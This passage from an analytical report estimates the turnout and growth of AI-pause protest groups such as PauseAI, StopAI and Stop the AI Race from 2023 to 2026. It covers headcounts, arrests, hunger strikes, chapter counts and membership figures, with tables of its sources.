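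The rally of close to 100 people was two and a half to three times the size of the San Francisco crowd of October 2023. If 50 of them had travelled to Washington for the conference, which is consistent with "dozens", the other 50 would be only slightly more than Elmore had gathered in San Francisco without a conference. The rally is therefore weak evidence that more people in any one city would come to a protest, though it is good evidence that PauseAI US could bring committed volunteers together from across the country by 2026, which it may not have been able to do in 2023.

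### San Francisco since July 2026

Stop the AI Race marched again on Saturday 11 July, from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds of people" in *Photos*, a picture story for the local news site Mission Local. The San Francisco Chronicle reported more than 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Financial Express gives the highest figure, about 400, without a source. Its article draws on Mission Local's photographs, a video and the Chronicle's report, so the writer was probably not there.

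"Hundreds" and "more than 200" are consistent, and both come from outlets with people at the scene. The safest estimate is somewhat more than 200 marchers, which would make the July protest slightly larger than the March one. If 400 people marched, the July protest was at least twice as large.

The July crowd may also have been more varied. Hindustan Times reports that the Chronicle found university students, AI workers and longtime city residents among the marchers. Financial Express lists rents, job cuts and environmental harm among their complaints, alongside the risk of extinction. Nobody measured how many people belonged to each group. One marcher the Chronicle interviewed was a fellow on a training programme for AI safety researchers, so the older network was still represented.

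Turnout fell sharply at the next march, on Thursday 17 September. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters, and Africanews (2026), in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, reported "dozens". They gathered outside Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought some 43,000 people to the city that week.

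The small crowd probably reflects the timing more than the group's support. Trazzi called the march a rapid response to events of the previous week and scheduled it from 9 a.m. to noon on a working day. On Tuesday 20 October, a different organisation, Irreplaceable, held a rally outside an OpenAI office in the city as part of a national walkout. Irreplaceable had been founded that summer by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions, and presumably had far more contacts than Trazzi. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) also reports about two dozen protesters there.

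On Saturday 14 November, Stop the AI Race returned to OpenAI to demand a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. The French news agency AFP put the crowd at about 150 and called this the group's fourth demonstration since March (*Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, La Nación). The table below lists four marches, in March, July, September and November, so it probably includes every San Francisco march the group has held. AFP also reported a rally in Washington that day, with Soares among the participants, but gave no headcount.

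Five days later, several groups protested as Anthropic's shares began trading. Elbadil, an Arabic-language news site, reports about 30 people outside the Nasdaq building in New York and roughly three times as many outside Anthropic in San Francisco. The New York protesters' other causes included immigration enforcement, wars and surveillance cameras. Both figures are weak evidence of turnout for an AI pause, because they come from a single second-hand source and the demands were mixed.

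| Date in 2026 | Place | Organiser | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 150 to 200 | Trazzi, in Financial Express; *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| Mon 13 April | Washington | PauseAI US | Close to 100 | De Simone |
| Sat 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | More than 200, perhaps 400 | Hunter; Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
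| Thu 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez; Africanews |
| Tue 20 October | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | KQED |
| Sat 14 November | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
| Sat 14 November | Washington | Not named | No count found | La Nación |
| Thu 19 November | San Francisco | Several groups | About 90 | Elbadil |
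| Thu 19 November | New York | Several groups | About 30 | Elbadil |

The three Saturday marches are the fairest comparison because the same group held them all in San Francisco. They drew 150 to 200 people, then somewhat over 200, then about 150. Turnout showed no upward trend over these eight months, although AI was in the news far more by November than in March. The November march may have lost a few people to the Washington rally, but the other rallies that day were mostly too far from San Francisco to affect its turnout.

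The trend in US turnout depends on which protests are compared. Comparing October 2023 with July 2026 shows growth by a factor of five or more, while comparing October 2023 with the September march shows a decline over nearly three years. Both comparisons are between an Elmore protest and a Trazzi march, and the second is also between a Saturday and a Thursday morning.

Of the 2026 counts, only the one from the Capitol can be attributed to PauseAI US alone. PauseAI supporters took part in some of the others, and in July they held a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters. But Stop the AI Race organized that march, and nobody recorded how many people had come through PauseAI. Irreplaceable is a coalition whose main aim is federal regulation, so its rally is included only as a comparison. That leaves two usable figures for PauseAI's own US turnout, 30 to 40 people in San Francisco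 in October 2023 and close to 100 in Washington two and a half years later. The Washington figure includes an unknown number of people who had travelled there for a conference.

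## StopAI: protesters, arrests and hunger strikers

StopAI's organisers often meant to break the law and get arrested at their OpenAI protests, so police, prosecutors and local reporters recorded names, dates and charges that nobody collects at a lawful rally. These records are good evidence about the few people who sat in doorways, but counts of the other protesters are as scarce as they are for PauseAI's American protests.

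### The blockades of autumn 2024

Stop AI's campaign of blockades at OpenAI began in September 2024, although Reichstadter told KQED that he and his co-defendants had blocked the company's doors "from October to February". A notice that Stop AI posted for the first trial date lists three actions by Kirchner and Reichstadter, who blocked the road outside OpenAI's Third Street office on 12 September and the entrance to its Florida Street office on 24 September and 21 October.

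Nobody seems to have published a headcount for any of the three, but the plan for October gives an idea of the scale. Remmelt (2024), one of the organisers, set it out a week in advance in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. A small group would sit in front of the gate until police arrested them, come back after their release, and repeat this until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Remmelt hoped that "more and more protestors" would join, but he named only two people willing to get arrested repeatedly, Sam and Guido, who were also the only defendants in StopAI's trial notice.

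No one has compiled an arrest total for that autumn, and one would be misleading. If police arrested both men on all three dates, the total would be six arrests of two people. Some arrests may also have led to no charge. When a reader predicted that police would "catch and release" the protesters, Remmelt replied that this was already happening.

### OpenAI's doors, 22 February 2025

StopAI's best-recorded protest took place on a Saturday afternoon outside OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district. *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, an article in San Francisco State University's student newspaper, Golden Gate Xpress, puts the crowd at about 35. There is also a lower figure of about two dozen. Both could be right if they refer to different times during the two-hour protest, in which case 35 is the better figure for peak attendance.

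StopAI called the protest to demand both a ban on advanced AI and an investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner ruled his death in November 2024 a suicide, which his parents dispute. His mother spoke to the student reporter about the case at length. Nobody recorded how many of the 35 protesters had come mainly for Balaji, so the crowd may overstate StopAI's own following.

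Far fewer people were willing to risk arrest. The group said beforehand that at least six would do so by sitting in front of the doors, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Golden Gate Xpress counted five people there. Police arrested three of them before cutting the chain the protesters had put on the doors. FOX LA also reports three arrests, citing the San Francisco Chronicle.

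Police may have arrested more than three people. The student newspaper doesn't report what happened to the other two people at the door after officers cut the chain. KQED names Reichstadter and Kaufmyn among several people police detained, and the student newspaper describes the arrest of Derek Allen, which makes three. Kirchner, who had announced the chaining through a bullhorn, later faced charges over the blockades. If police also arrested him that afternoon, there were at least four arrests.

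The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* says police "cited" the protesters who refused to move. In California, officers can arrest someone for a minor offence and release them with a citation, so "detained", "arrested" and "cited" may all describe the same people. The safest reading is that police arrested at least three people and probably no more than five.

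The sign-up page listed 75 Stop AI registrants as "Went" for that afternoon, so the show-up rate was 32% if 24 people came and 47% if 35 did. The page invited people to a "legal protest", so signing up didn't imply willingness to sit in front of the doors.

### Protests without arrests

StopAI also held lawful protests, but there is far less evidence about them. For the protest on 10 January 2025, 18 people registered, and StopAI promised that participants would "just plan to hold signs". The group announced peaceful protests outside the same office for 18 April and 25 July. Neither press release gives an expected turnout, and there seems to be no record of a headcount or an arrest on either date, so it is unclear whether the July protest was larger than the one in February.

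Registrations for other StopAI protests at that address varied widely. Stop AI's *Next Protest At OpenAI* lists 40 registrants, and a separate page with almost the same title, Stop AI's *Next Protest at OpenAI*, lists 13. A protest hosted by "Yakko", the name used by StopAI leader Matthew Hall, had 42 registrants, and another had 23 people marked "Going" before it took place.

If the show-up rate from February held at these protests, 42 registrations would mean 13 to 20 people and 18 would mean six to eight. This conversion is rough because it relies on a single, unusual event, as Balaji's case may have attracted people who didn't sign up through StopAI. But it suggests that the group's ordinary protests were considerably smaller than the one in February.

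### Hunger strikers in San Francisco and London

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike over AI. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that one of them, Reichstadter, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's office on 1 September, taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. He wanted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to meet him and to call for an end to AI development. After 30 days without a response, he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

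The other two hunger strikers were outside Google DeepMind in London. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* reports that Denys Sheremet, aged 25, began refusing food on 5 September, and that Trazzi joined briefly before stopping on medical advice. Trazzi said in his statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, that he was there to support Reichstadter.

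Neither London account describes the men as members of StopAI, and Sheremet asked AI companies for a pause rather than a permanent ban. StopAI therefore had one hunger striker, and the wider movement had three. Trazzi later led the San Francisco marches of 2026, which drew far more people than his hunger strike. A tiny action can therefore at least bring forward an organiser of larger ones.

Reichstadter's 30 days outside Anthropic are evidence of his commitment, but they don't indicate how many people agreed with him.

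### November and December 2025

By November, Kaufmyn had joined Kirchner and Reichstadter as a defendant. Eighteen people registered for StopAI's press conference outside the courthouse before the defendants' hearing on the 21st. Kirchner, a co-founder who had taken part in nearly all of the group's known blockades, failed to appear at the hearing. StopAI accused him of assaulting a fellow member, and he announced that he was no longer associated with the group.

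Police arrested Reichstadter again outside OpenAI on Thursday 4 December, allegedly for defying a judge's order to stay away from the building. The day before, he had said on social media that he would keep protesting there. KQED mentions no other arrest.

| Date | Action | Present | Risking arrest | Arrested or charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | Road blockade, OpenAI, Third Street | No count found | At least 2 | 2 charged |
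| 24 September 2024 | Entrance blockade, OpenAI, Florida Street | No count found | At least 2 | 2 charged |
| 21 October 2024 | Entrance blockade, OpenAI, Florida Street | No count found; "small group" planned | At least 2 | 2 charged |
| 10 January 2025 | Lawful protest, OpenAI | No count found; 18 registered | None planned | None found |
| 22 February 2025 | Protest and door blockade, OpenAI | About 24 to 35; 75 registered | At least 6 announced, 5 at the door | At least 3 arrested |
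| 18 April 2025 | Lawful protest planned, OpenAI | No count found | None planned | None found |
| 25 July 2025 | Lawful protest planned, OpenAI | No count found | None planned | None found |
| From 1 September 2025 | Hunger strike, Anthropic | 1 striker | – | None found |
| From 5 September 2025 | Hunger strike, Google DeepMind, not by StopAI | 2 strikers | – | None found |
| 21 November 2025 | Press conference, San Francisco court | No count found; 18 registered | None planned | None found |
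| 4 December 2025 | Protest by Reichstadter, OpenAI | No count found | At least 1 | 1 arrested |

### How large was the core?

Kirchner, Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Allen are each linked to more than one of the StopAI actions in the table. With Hall and Remmelt, who helped organise the October blockade, StopAI had six known organisers and blockaders by the end of 2025. This fits KQED's description of StopAI as mostly a small group of people who once lived together in a West Oakland house.

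Six seems slightly too low, because it leaves out Valerie Sizemore, whom Goldman names as one of StopAI's five co-leaders in April 2026. Those five and the two co-founders the group had removed make at least seven people who had led StopAI at some point, though probably not all at once.

Recurring names also allow a more formal estimate of how many people were willing to risk arrest. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of animals in both. Here the first catch would be the two men charged over the autumn blockades, and the second the five people at OpenAI's door in February. If both men were among the five, the estimate is 2 × 5 / 2, or five people. If Reichstadter sat down but Kirchner only held the bullhorn, one man was in both groups and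 the estimate is 2 × 5 / 1, or ten.

The estimate is imprecise because it doubles depending on where one man was sitting. The method also assumes that everyone is equally likely to turn up in each catch, but StopAI's founders put themselves forward every time. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Five to ten is therefore a reasonable guess for the size of the core in early 2025, though it is more likely to be too low than too high.

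All these methods depend on who was named. Reporters interview spokespeople, and court records cover only defendants, so someone who came to every protest, held a sign and went home would not be counted. The total for the whole period also includes people who left during it, such as Kirchner.

### From arrests to support

An arrest is easy to verify because several parties record it independently. The police book or cite the person, prosecutors file charges, and reporters can check both. The protesters also have a reason to publicise it, especially if they want a trial. The three defendants of November 2025 readily admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause.

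The number of arrests depends mainly on how many people choose to get arrested. On 22 February 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, officers told the group at the door that they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Anyone who accepted that offer would have avoided arrest while supporting the cause just as much. Arrest counts therefore don't show whether a group has 30 supporters or 3,000.

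Even fewer people have stood trial. By June 2026 a jury had convicted Kaufmyn on four counts over the February blockade, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. Gazetteer SF describes her as the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. The courts' schedule and Kirchner's disappearance are among the reasons only one person stood trial, so the number of trials doesn't measure the group's size.

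Publicity is also a poor measure of support. In November 2025, a single member of the defence team made national headlines by serving Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. When Kaufmyn held a press conference at City Hall before her trial in 2026, about 20 StopAI members came, by Gazetteer SF's count, but only one news outlet did. The reporter called the event poorly attended, "like most Stop AI events". Kaufmyn blamed short notice, as the court had told her only the previous Thursday when to appear.

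Those 20 people are the closest figure to a membership count, since StopAI doesn't seem to have published one. The reporter may have called everyone who stood with the group a member, and members who had to work that morning would have been left out. It isn't clear whether Reichstadter, who spoke at the press conference, was a member. Gazetteer SF describes him as "currently affiliated" with StopAI, although the group said it had removed him.

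## Cities and countries on the coordinated protest days

PauseAI tends to describe its growth by where protests were held rather than how many people attended. Its website lists among its milestones protests "across thirteen countries" in May 2024 and a larger global protest in February 2025, "adding Kenya and DRC [the Democratic Republic of the Congo] to the mix". It gives no headcount for either. The only evidence that the 2025 protest was "larger" seems to be a longer list of cities, which doesn't show that more people attended.

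PauseAI timed these coordinated protests around AI summits. It held one before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, one before the Seoul summit in May 2024 and one around the Paris summit in February 2025. It also called one for November 2024, when government AI safety institutes met in San Francisco, but that one is not among the milestones.

### October 2023: seven cities, or eight

PauseAI (2023) gave two site counts on its page for the protest of 21 October. The list at the top had seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release further down listed one city in each of eight countries, including Jerusalem and Berlin but not Boston. The organisers were still announcing the seven cities the day before the protest, so seven is the better count of planned sites.

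An earlier list from Campaign for AI Safety also had seven places, but only San Francisco, London and The Hague were still on the list on the eve of the protest. The other four were Jerusalem, Brussels and unnamed places in Italy and Germany.

It is harder to establish where people actually gathered. There are rough figures for San Francisco (30 to 40 people) and London (probably fewer than 50). The Copenhagen protest probably went ahead too, because a February 2025 protest there was advertised as the city's second, and October 2023 is the only earlier coordinated day with Copenhagen on a surviving list. There seem to be no headcounts or first-hand accounts for Boston, The Hague, Melbourne or Ottawa. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) wrote afterwards that "voices around the world united", but did not name any cities.

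### May 2024: thirteen countries

The press also reported protests in thirteen countries on Monday 13 May 2024. Gordon, writing for TIME, named six of them: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted 14 cities instead, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo.

Fourteen cities in thirteen countries is possible only if one country had protests in two cities and every other country had them in one. But activists had planned protests in at least three American cities: New York, San Francisco, and Portland, Oregon. An early draft of the announcement by PauseAI (2024) listed only San Francisco and Berlin, and the Portland protest appears in Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality's *PauseAI Protest* (2024). Three American cities and one in each of twelve other countries would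 make fifteen. Either one of the American protests fell through, or DailyAI's count missed one, or there were fewer than thirteen countries.

The count of thirteen countries most likely came from PauseAI, since the reporters are unlikely to have checked every site. TIME published Gordon's article at 11.20 p.m. UTC on the day of the protest, almost an hour and a half before Portland's protesters were due to start in Pioneer Square. The timing doesn't make the count wrong, because the New York protest was enough to include the United States. But a reporter in London who published that evening had little chance to confirm protests in a dozen other countries.

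London is the only site where independent observers described the crowd. Seven of the thirteen countries where protests were planned don't seem to be named anywhere.

### November 2024: the missing milestone

PauseAI's index of its web pages lists an "International PauseAI Protest November 2024", but it is unclear how many sites the group planned. Local organisers planned protests in at least three places. PauseAI invited Londoners to protest on 21 November and ask the government to return from San Francisco with a treaty. The other two protests were planned for the University of Victoria in Canada and the port of Skopelos, a Greek island.

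*Pause AI & Stop AGI International Protest! Greece* (2024) invited people to "put Skopelos on a map of international solidarity", which one person with a sign could do. In Victoria, Trim (2024) wrote in *PauseAI Protest at UVic* that he would be there between classes and added, "if you don't see anyone, feel free to hold a sign".

None of the three seems to have a headcount. PauseAI may have left the day out of its milestones because it was small or because the list is selective. The milestones alone don't show whether the number of sites rose steadily from one coordinated protest to the next.

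### February 2025: eighteen cities

For the Paris summit, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed protests planned for 7 to 11 February in 18 cities across 16 countries. Details for Zürich and Milan were still to come. PauseAI NYC gave the same total when it advertised its own protest alongside "17 other PauseAI protests", but presumably took the number from the same list.

Three of the 18 cities were in Africa: Kinshasa in DR Congo, Brazzaville in the Republic of the Congo, and N'Djaména in Chad. Kenya wasn't on the list, although PauseAI later named it in its milestones as one of the new countries. Chad and the Republic of the Congo don't appear in the milestones. A Kenyan group may have joined late and the other two protests may not have taken place, or PauseAI may have just picked two examples.

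Only London, Melbourne and Copenhagen were on both this list and the final list for October 2023. San Francisco, Boston, Ottawa and The Hague had dropped off, leaving no city in the Netherlands, where PauseAI began. Brazil, one of the countries Gordon named in May 2024, was also missing. The list grew because PauseAI found new places faster than it lost old ones, which is less secure growth than adding cities to a stable base.

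London's protest went ahead but was smaller than the one in May 2024. Baird and Miller's sign-up page, *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, showed seven people as "Going" before the event. That week, the local newspaper Westminster Extra interviewed Miller about the group's call for a treaty (*Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*). There seems to be no headcount for Paris, where the politicians were.

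Copenhagen's organiser promised a printed sign to everyone who registered and dinner at a nearby restaurant afterwards, which suggests that they expected a fairly small group. *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* describes plans for an information session with pizza and a group photograph, followed by a candlelit vigil for anyone afraid for the future, whether because of AI, climate change, war or asteroids. The information session and photograph were explicitly in support of PauseAI's protest, but the vigil wouldn't qualify as a pause protest, so people who came only for the vigil shouldn't count towards turnout.

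### Planned and held site counts

| Date | Planned sites | Planned countries | Sites with evidence that people gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | 7 (8 in the press release) | 6 (8 in the press release) | 2, San Francisco and London; probably also Copenhagen |
| 13 May 2024 | 14 or 15 | 13 | 1, London |
| November 2024 | At least 3 | At least 3 | None found |
| 7 to 11 February 2025 | 18 | 16 | 1, London; PauseAI also names DR Congo and Kenya |

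The last column gives minimum counts. A protest of five people in Trondheim would rarely make the news, and photographs posted to a chat server or a social network are hard to find years later. The count of one for February 2025 therefore does not mean that only one of the 18 protests took place.

PauseAI's record from 2023 gives a rough idea of how often planned protests fell through. Of the twelve single-city protests that PauseAI itself is known to have planned that year, it marks one as cancelled, a protest planned for 18 July outside the United Nations in New York. If coordinated sites failed at the same rate, 16 or 17 of the 18 would have gone ahead. The true number may well be lower, because a site that depends on one new volunteer is more likely to fall through than a protest planned on its own.

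### Fewer dates, about as many places

PauseAI protested much more often in its first months than later. Its list of past protests has fourteen entries from May to November 2023. The international protest in October is one entry, though it was held in seven places.

| Month in 2023 | Entries | Not officially PauseAI's | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| June | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| July | 2 | 0 | 2 |
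| August | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| September | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| October | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| November | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 20 |

The four May protests listed began within six days of one another, and the one at Google DeepMind lasted from 19 to 22 May. Six of the fourteen listed protests were in London. No headcount seems to exist for three of those six, one held on 29 June at the government's Office for AI and two in July at the Foreign Office.

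Some early protests took advantage of temporary opportunities, such as Sam Altman's travels around the world that spring. The Melbourne protest of 16 June took place at a convention centre where he was due to speak.

Protests had already slowed to one a month by August, so the coordinated day in October didn't cause the decline. PauseAI's list shows no protests in December 2023 or January 2024, and a later version adds only the one outside OpenAI on 12 February.

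Besides the February protest, PauseAI's web pages list two dates in 2024 (the coordinated protests in May and November) and three in 2025 (the Paris summit in February, Google DeepMind in June and Amsterdam in December). There were therefore three dates a year, down from fourteen in seven months of 2023. The number of places hardly changed, with 20 in 2023, at least 18 in 2024 (one in February, 14 in May and at least three in November) and 20 in 2025. A few coordinated protests replaced the frequent single-city ones, but PauseAI doesn't seem to have planned protests in more places per year.

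This comparison probably exaggerates the fall in the number of protest dates, because PauseAI US and other national groups could hold protests that the global organisation didn't list. The index of pages also includes a three-day picket near OpenAI without giving the year.

PauseAI seems to have moved away from coordinated days since then. For the AI summit in India in February 2026, it asked supporters to sign a petition and email policymakers. The same index lists a demonstration announced for that month at the European Parliament in Brussels, and the large London march took place five days later. Gathering people in one city makes the crowd larger but reduces the number of protest sites.

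### Why places can multiply when people don't

The number of cities in a coordinated protest can rise while total turnout falls. For example, if seven cities each hold a protest of 15 people, total turnout is 105. If 18 cities take part the next time with five people each, the number of cities has risen by 157%, but turnout has fallen by 14% to 90. An organiser could truthfully call the second protest the most widespread yet, and many readers would take that to mean the largest.

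Adding a city is often easier than adding people to an existing protest. Doubling a crowd of 20 means persuading 20 more people in the same city to come, while adding a city takes one willing volunteer. PauseAI looks for these volunteers by inviting readers of its announcements to get in touch on Discord if their city isn't listed.

A new site can also divide an existing crowd. The February 2025 list included Oslo, Kristiansand and Trondheim in Norway. If everyone who protested in Kristiansand and Trondheim would otherwise have travelled to Oslo, the two extra sites added nobody. In June 2025, PauseCon instead brought volunteers from other countries to the Google DeepMind protest, which counts as only one site.

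Geographic spread is still worth measuring because a politician in Oslo is more likely to notice five people outside the Norwegian parliament than 50 in London, and a city's first protest can help a volunteer find others nearby.

### How many people took part worldwide

PauseAI doesn't seem to have published a worldwide headcount for any of these days. The only headcount from a pause protest outside Britain and the United States comes from a separate protest in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. PauseAI (2025) reports that around 25 people urged the Dutch government and ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced AI chips, to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence. The figure is self-reported, but it is small enough to count easily and not an obvious exaggeration.

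The Amsterdam headcount can't be used to tell whether Dutch turnout grew, because there are no headcounts for the protests in The Hague in August and October 2023. There also seem to be none for any protest in Brussels, Berlin, Copenhagen or Melbourne. The Amsterdam protest drew 25 people, even though it was held on a weekend in the country where PauseAI began, two and a half years after its founding. This suggests that an average of 20 across all the uncounted cities would be a generous estimate.

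A worldwide total therefore requires guessing the turnout in those cities. The table uses an assumed average of 2 to 20 people per city. The lower figure allows for a few sites where nobody came. The assumed ranges for London are 10 to 49 people in October 2023, 17 to 25 in May 2024 and 5 to 19 in February 2025.

| Date | Cities with some headcount | Other planned cities | Possible worldwide total |
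|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco and London, 40 to 89 | 5 | 50 to 190 |
| 13 May 2024 | London, 17 to 25 | 13 | 40 to 290 |
| 7 to 11 February 2025 | London, 5 to 19 | 17 | 40 to 360 |

These ranges are too wide to show whether turnout grew or shrank. Only the upper end rises, because each later protest had more cities where nobody recorded the crowd size. There is too little information about November 2024 to estimate even a range.

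Whether the worldwide total grew between October 2023 and February 2025 depends mostly on the average crowd in the uncounted cities. With the midpoints for San Francisco and London, and eight people in every other city both times, the total would have risen from about 105 to about 148, or roughly 40%, while the number of planned sites rose by 157%. If the other cities averaged only five people in February 2025, the total would have been about 97, slightly fewer than in October 2023.

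## Members, volunteers and local groups

Hardly anyone counted the protesters in cities other than London and San Francisco, but PauseAI has published totals for its members, volunteers and branches since 2024. These totals could show whether the organisation behind the protests was growing, but PauseAI uses "member" in more than one sense and often gives a total without defining the term.

### Twenty people in Britain

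PauseAI UK's figures are the most informative because Miller stated the hours that volunteers gave. His *One Year of PauseAI UK*, from the first half of 2026, reviewed the chapter's work and appealed for funds. A reader asked how many dedicated volunteers the chapter had, guessing that five to ten gave more than five hours a week. Miller replied that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, not counting time at events, and that maybe 100 would "fairly reliably" take part in events or activities when prompted.

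These numbers don't look inflated, although Miller was asking for donations and so had a reason to overstate them. In the same reply, he confirmed that a film screening in Parliament, which he had listed among the year's achievements, had drawn only two MPs and one member of the House of Lords.

Twenty people who each gave the minimum of three hours a month would contribute 60 hours a month between them, less than half of one full-time job, although some surely give far more. Still, Miller says he largely ran the chapter by himself about a year earlier, so a core of 20 is clear growth, though from almost nothing. It is also two to four times the five to ten people willing to risk arrest for StopAI in early 2025.

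The looser figure of 100 regulars helps explain the February 2026 march. If PauseAI accounted for about 150 of the marchers and most of its regulars came, regulars would have made up more than half of its group. But some of the 100 may have become regulars because of the march.

PauseAI UK doesn't seem to have published a total membership figure. Miller says London has more PauseAI members than any other city, but doesn't give a number. His target is 10,000 dedicated volunteers, whom he defines as people who spend five hours a month on PauseAI, including events. Some of the 20 might not meet that definition, and some of the 100 would meet it by going to a protest and a social evening, so the 20 are not a proper baseline for progress towards the 10,000.

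### How 2,000 members became 600

In *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, a 2024 appeal for money to support local organisers, PauseAI reported a community of about 2,000 members and 100 registered volunteers. In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI said it had grown to "over 600 members". Taken literally, these figures would mean that membership had fallen by about 70%.

The figure of 2,000 in the 2024 funding appeal appears to be the number of accounts on PauseAI's Discord server. Trazzi, who gave a small amount to the appeal, wondered in a comment whether the 2,000 were "discord members". A PauseAI funding roadmap gives the same two numbers as the appeal, listing "2000+ members in our Discord server" and "100+ volunteers" among the group's achievements.

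The roadmap is undated, but its figures must date from about the end of 2024 or earlier, because it lists hiring an organising director as a plan and PauseAI had one by then. Although the roadmap was still online in June 2026, its figures don't show that the server stopped growing at 2,000. PauseAI gave an earlier total of "over 1500 people" on its website in October 2024. That text may already have been out of date, so the difference of 500 can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

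It is less clear who the 600 were. In its growth strategy, PauseAI says people become members by filling in a form on its website. They formally become volunteers later, if they have found a team, are willing to give time and sign an agreement. The 600 could be people who had filled in the form or those the national chapters had registered. They presumably didn't include everyone who had signed PauseAI's public statement, which had over 700 signatures according to the same newsletter.

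People who sign up through the form on PauseAI's join page may be called members or volunteers, depending on who is describing them. In describing how it receives newcomers, PauseAI calls them volunteers from the start, before anyone has spoken to them.

In about June 2026, PauseAI's leaders wrote that around 200 people apply to volunteer every month. At that rate, PauseAI would receive 2,400 applications in a year, more than the number of accounts on its server in 2024. After someone applies, the onboarding team invites them to a one-to-one call and asks them to help a local group, start one or join a team. But the leaders also wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, so many applicants may never have had that call.

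PauseAI France had more than 100 paying members at the same time. This seems to be the only membership figure based on paid subscriptions, which are a stricter test than filling in a form. It isn't comparable with Miller's 100, because someone can pay every year and never attend an event.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2024 | Over 1,500 | People on the Discord server | PauseAI |
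| 2024 | About 2,000 | Discord accounts, also called "members" | PauseAI; PauseAI |
| 2024 | About 100 | Registered volunteers, hours not stated | PauseAI |
| September 2025 | Over 600 | "Members", not defined | PauseAI |
| First half of 2026 | About 20 | UK volunteers giving more than three hours a month behind the scenes | Miller |
| First half of 2026 | Perhaps 100 | UK volunteers who fairly reliably take part when asked | Miller |
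| About June 2026 | More than 100 | Paying members in France | PauseAI's leaders |
| About June 2026 | About 200 a month | Applications to volunteer | PauseAI's leaders |

There seem to be no published figures for newsletter subscribers in any year, or for volunteers worldwide after 2024. The 100 volunteers registered worldwide in 2024 may not be comparable to the 100 or so British regulars of 2026, because the volunteers had signed an agreement, while the regulars were people who often turned up.

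PauseAI does set hours for one small group of volunteers. It offers a stipend to people who volunteer an average of eight hours a week, though its conditions exclude American citizens and residents. Eight hours a week is about 35 a month, more than eleven times Miller's threshold. The 2024 appeal sought enough money for 20 such organisers, and one donor gave enough to cover the whole target. At the end of 2025, PauseAI asked for enough to fund ten in 2026. PauseAI may have had other money for stipends, and nobody seems to have published how many people received one in either year, so the smaller request doesn't show that the number of committed organisers had halved.

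### Thirteen national groups plus four

PauseAI had chapters in 13 countries in September 2025, according to the newsletter that mentioned 600 members. Two months later, PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reported that volunteers in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India had recently formed groups, "taking us to a total of 15 worldwide".

Adding the four new groups to the 13 counted in September gives 17, two more than the later total of 15. Either PauseAI had already counted two of the new groups in September and gained only two countries in the next two months, or it gained four and lost two when older groups closed. The totals are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to measure how many groups fail.

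In about June 2026, PauseAI's leaders wrote that they were making contacts in Asia but had not yet built "an organised presence in Asia". If so, the Indian group that PauseAI had counted as a national chapter in November either no longer existed or had never been substantial. The leaders gave the total as "more than fifteen" national groups, so the number had grown slowly at most since November, unless they were rounding down heavily.

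The number of groups that took action is a more useful measure. Twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's campaign around the Indian AI summit of February 2026. PauseAI had 15 chapters in November, which suggests that most were active, and some of the others may have skipped the campaign because they were busy with their own work.

A protest doesn't require a local chapter. PauseAI planned protests in 16 countries in February 2025, seven months before it claimed chapters in 13. Counts of protest countries and chapters measure different things, so 13 protest countries in 2024 and 15 chapters in 2025 would not show growth.

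### American local groups: 20, 30, 35 or 50

The number of local groups in the United States appears to have more than doubled in a few months of 2026, but the figures come from different people, who may not have counted the same thing.

There seems to be no figure for 2024. In April 2025, De Simone wrote in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* that the organisation hoped to expand its grassroots work "rapidly in the coming months" and needed volunteers to spend five to ten hours a week running local groups. He evidently expected more groups soon, but didn't say how many already existed.

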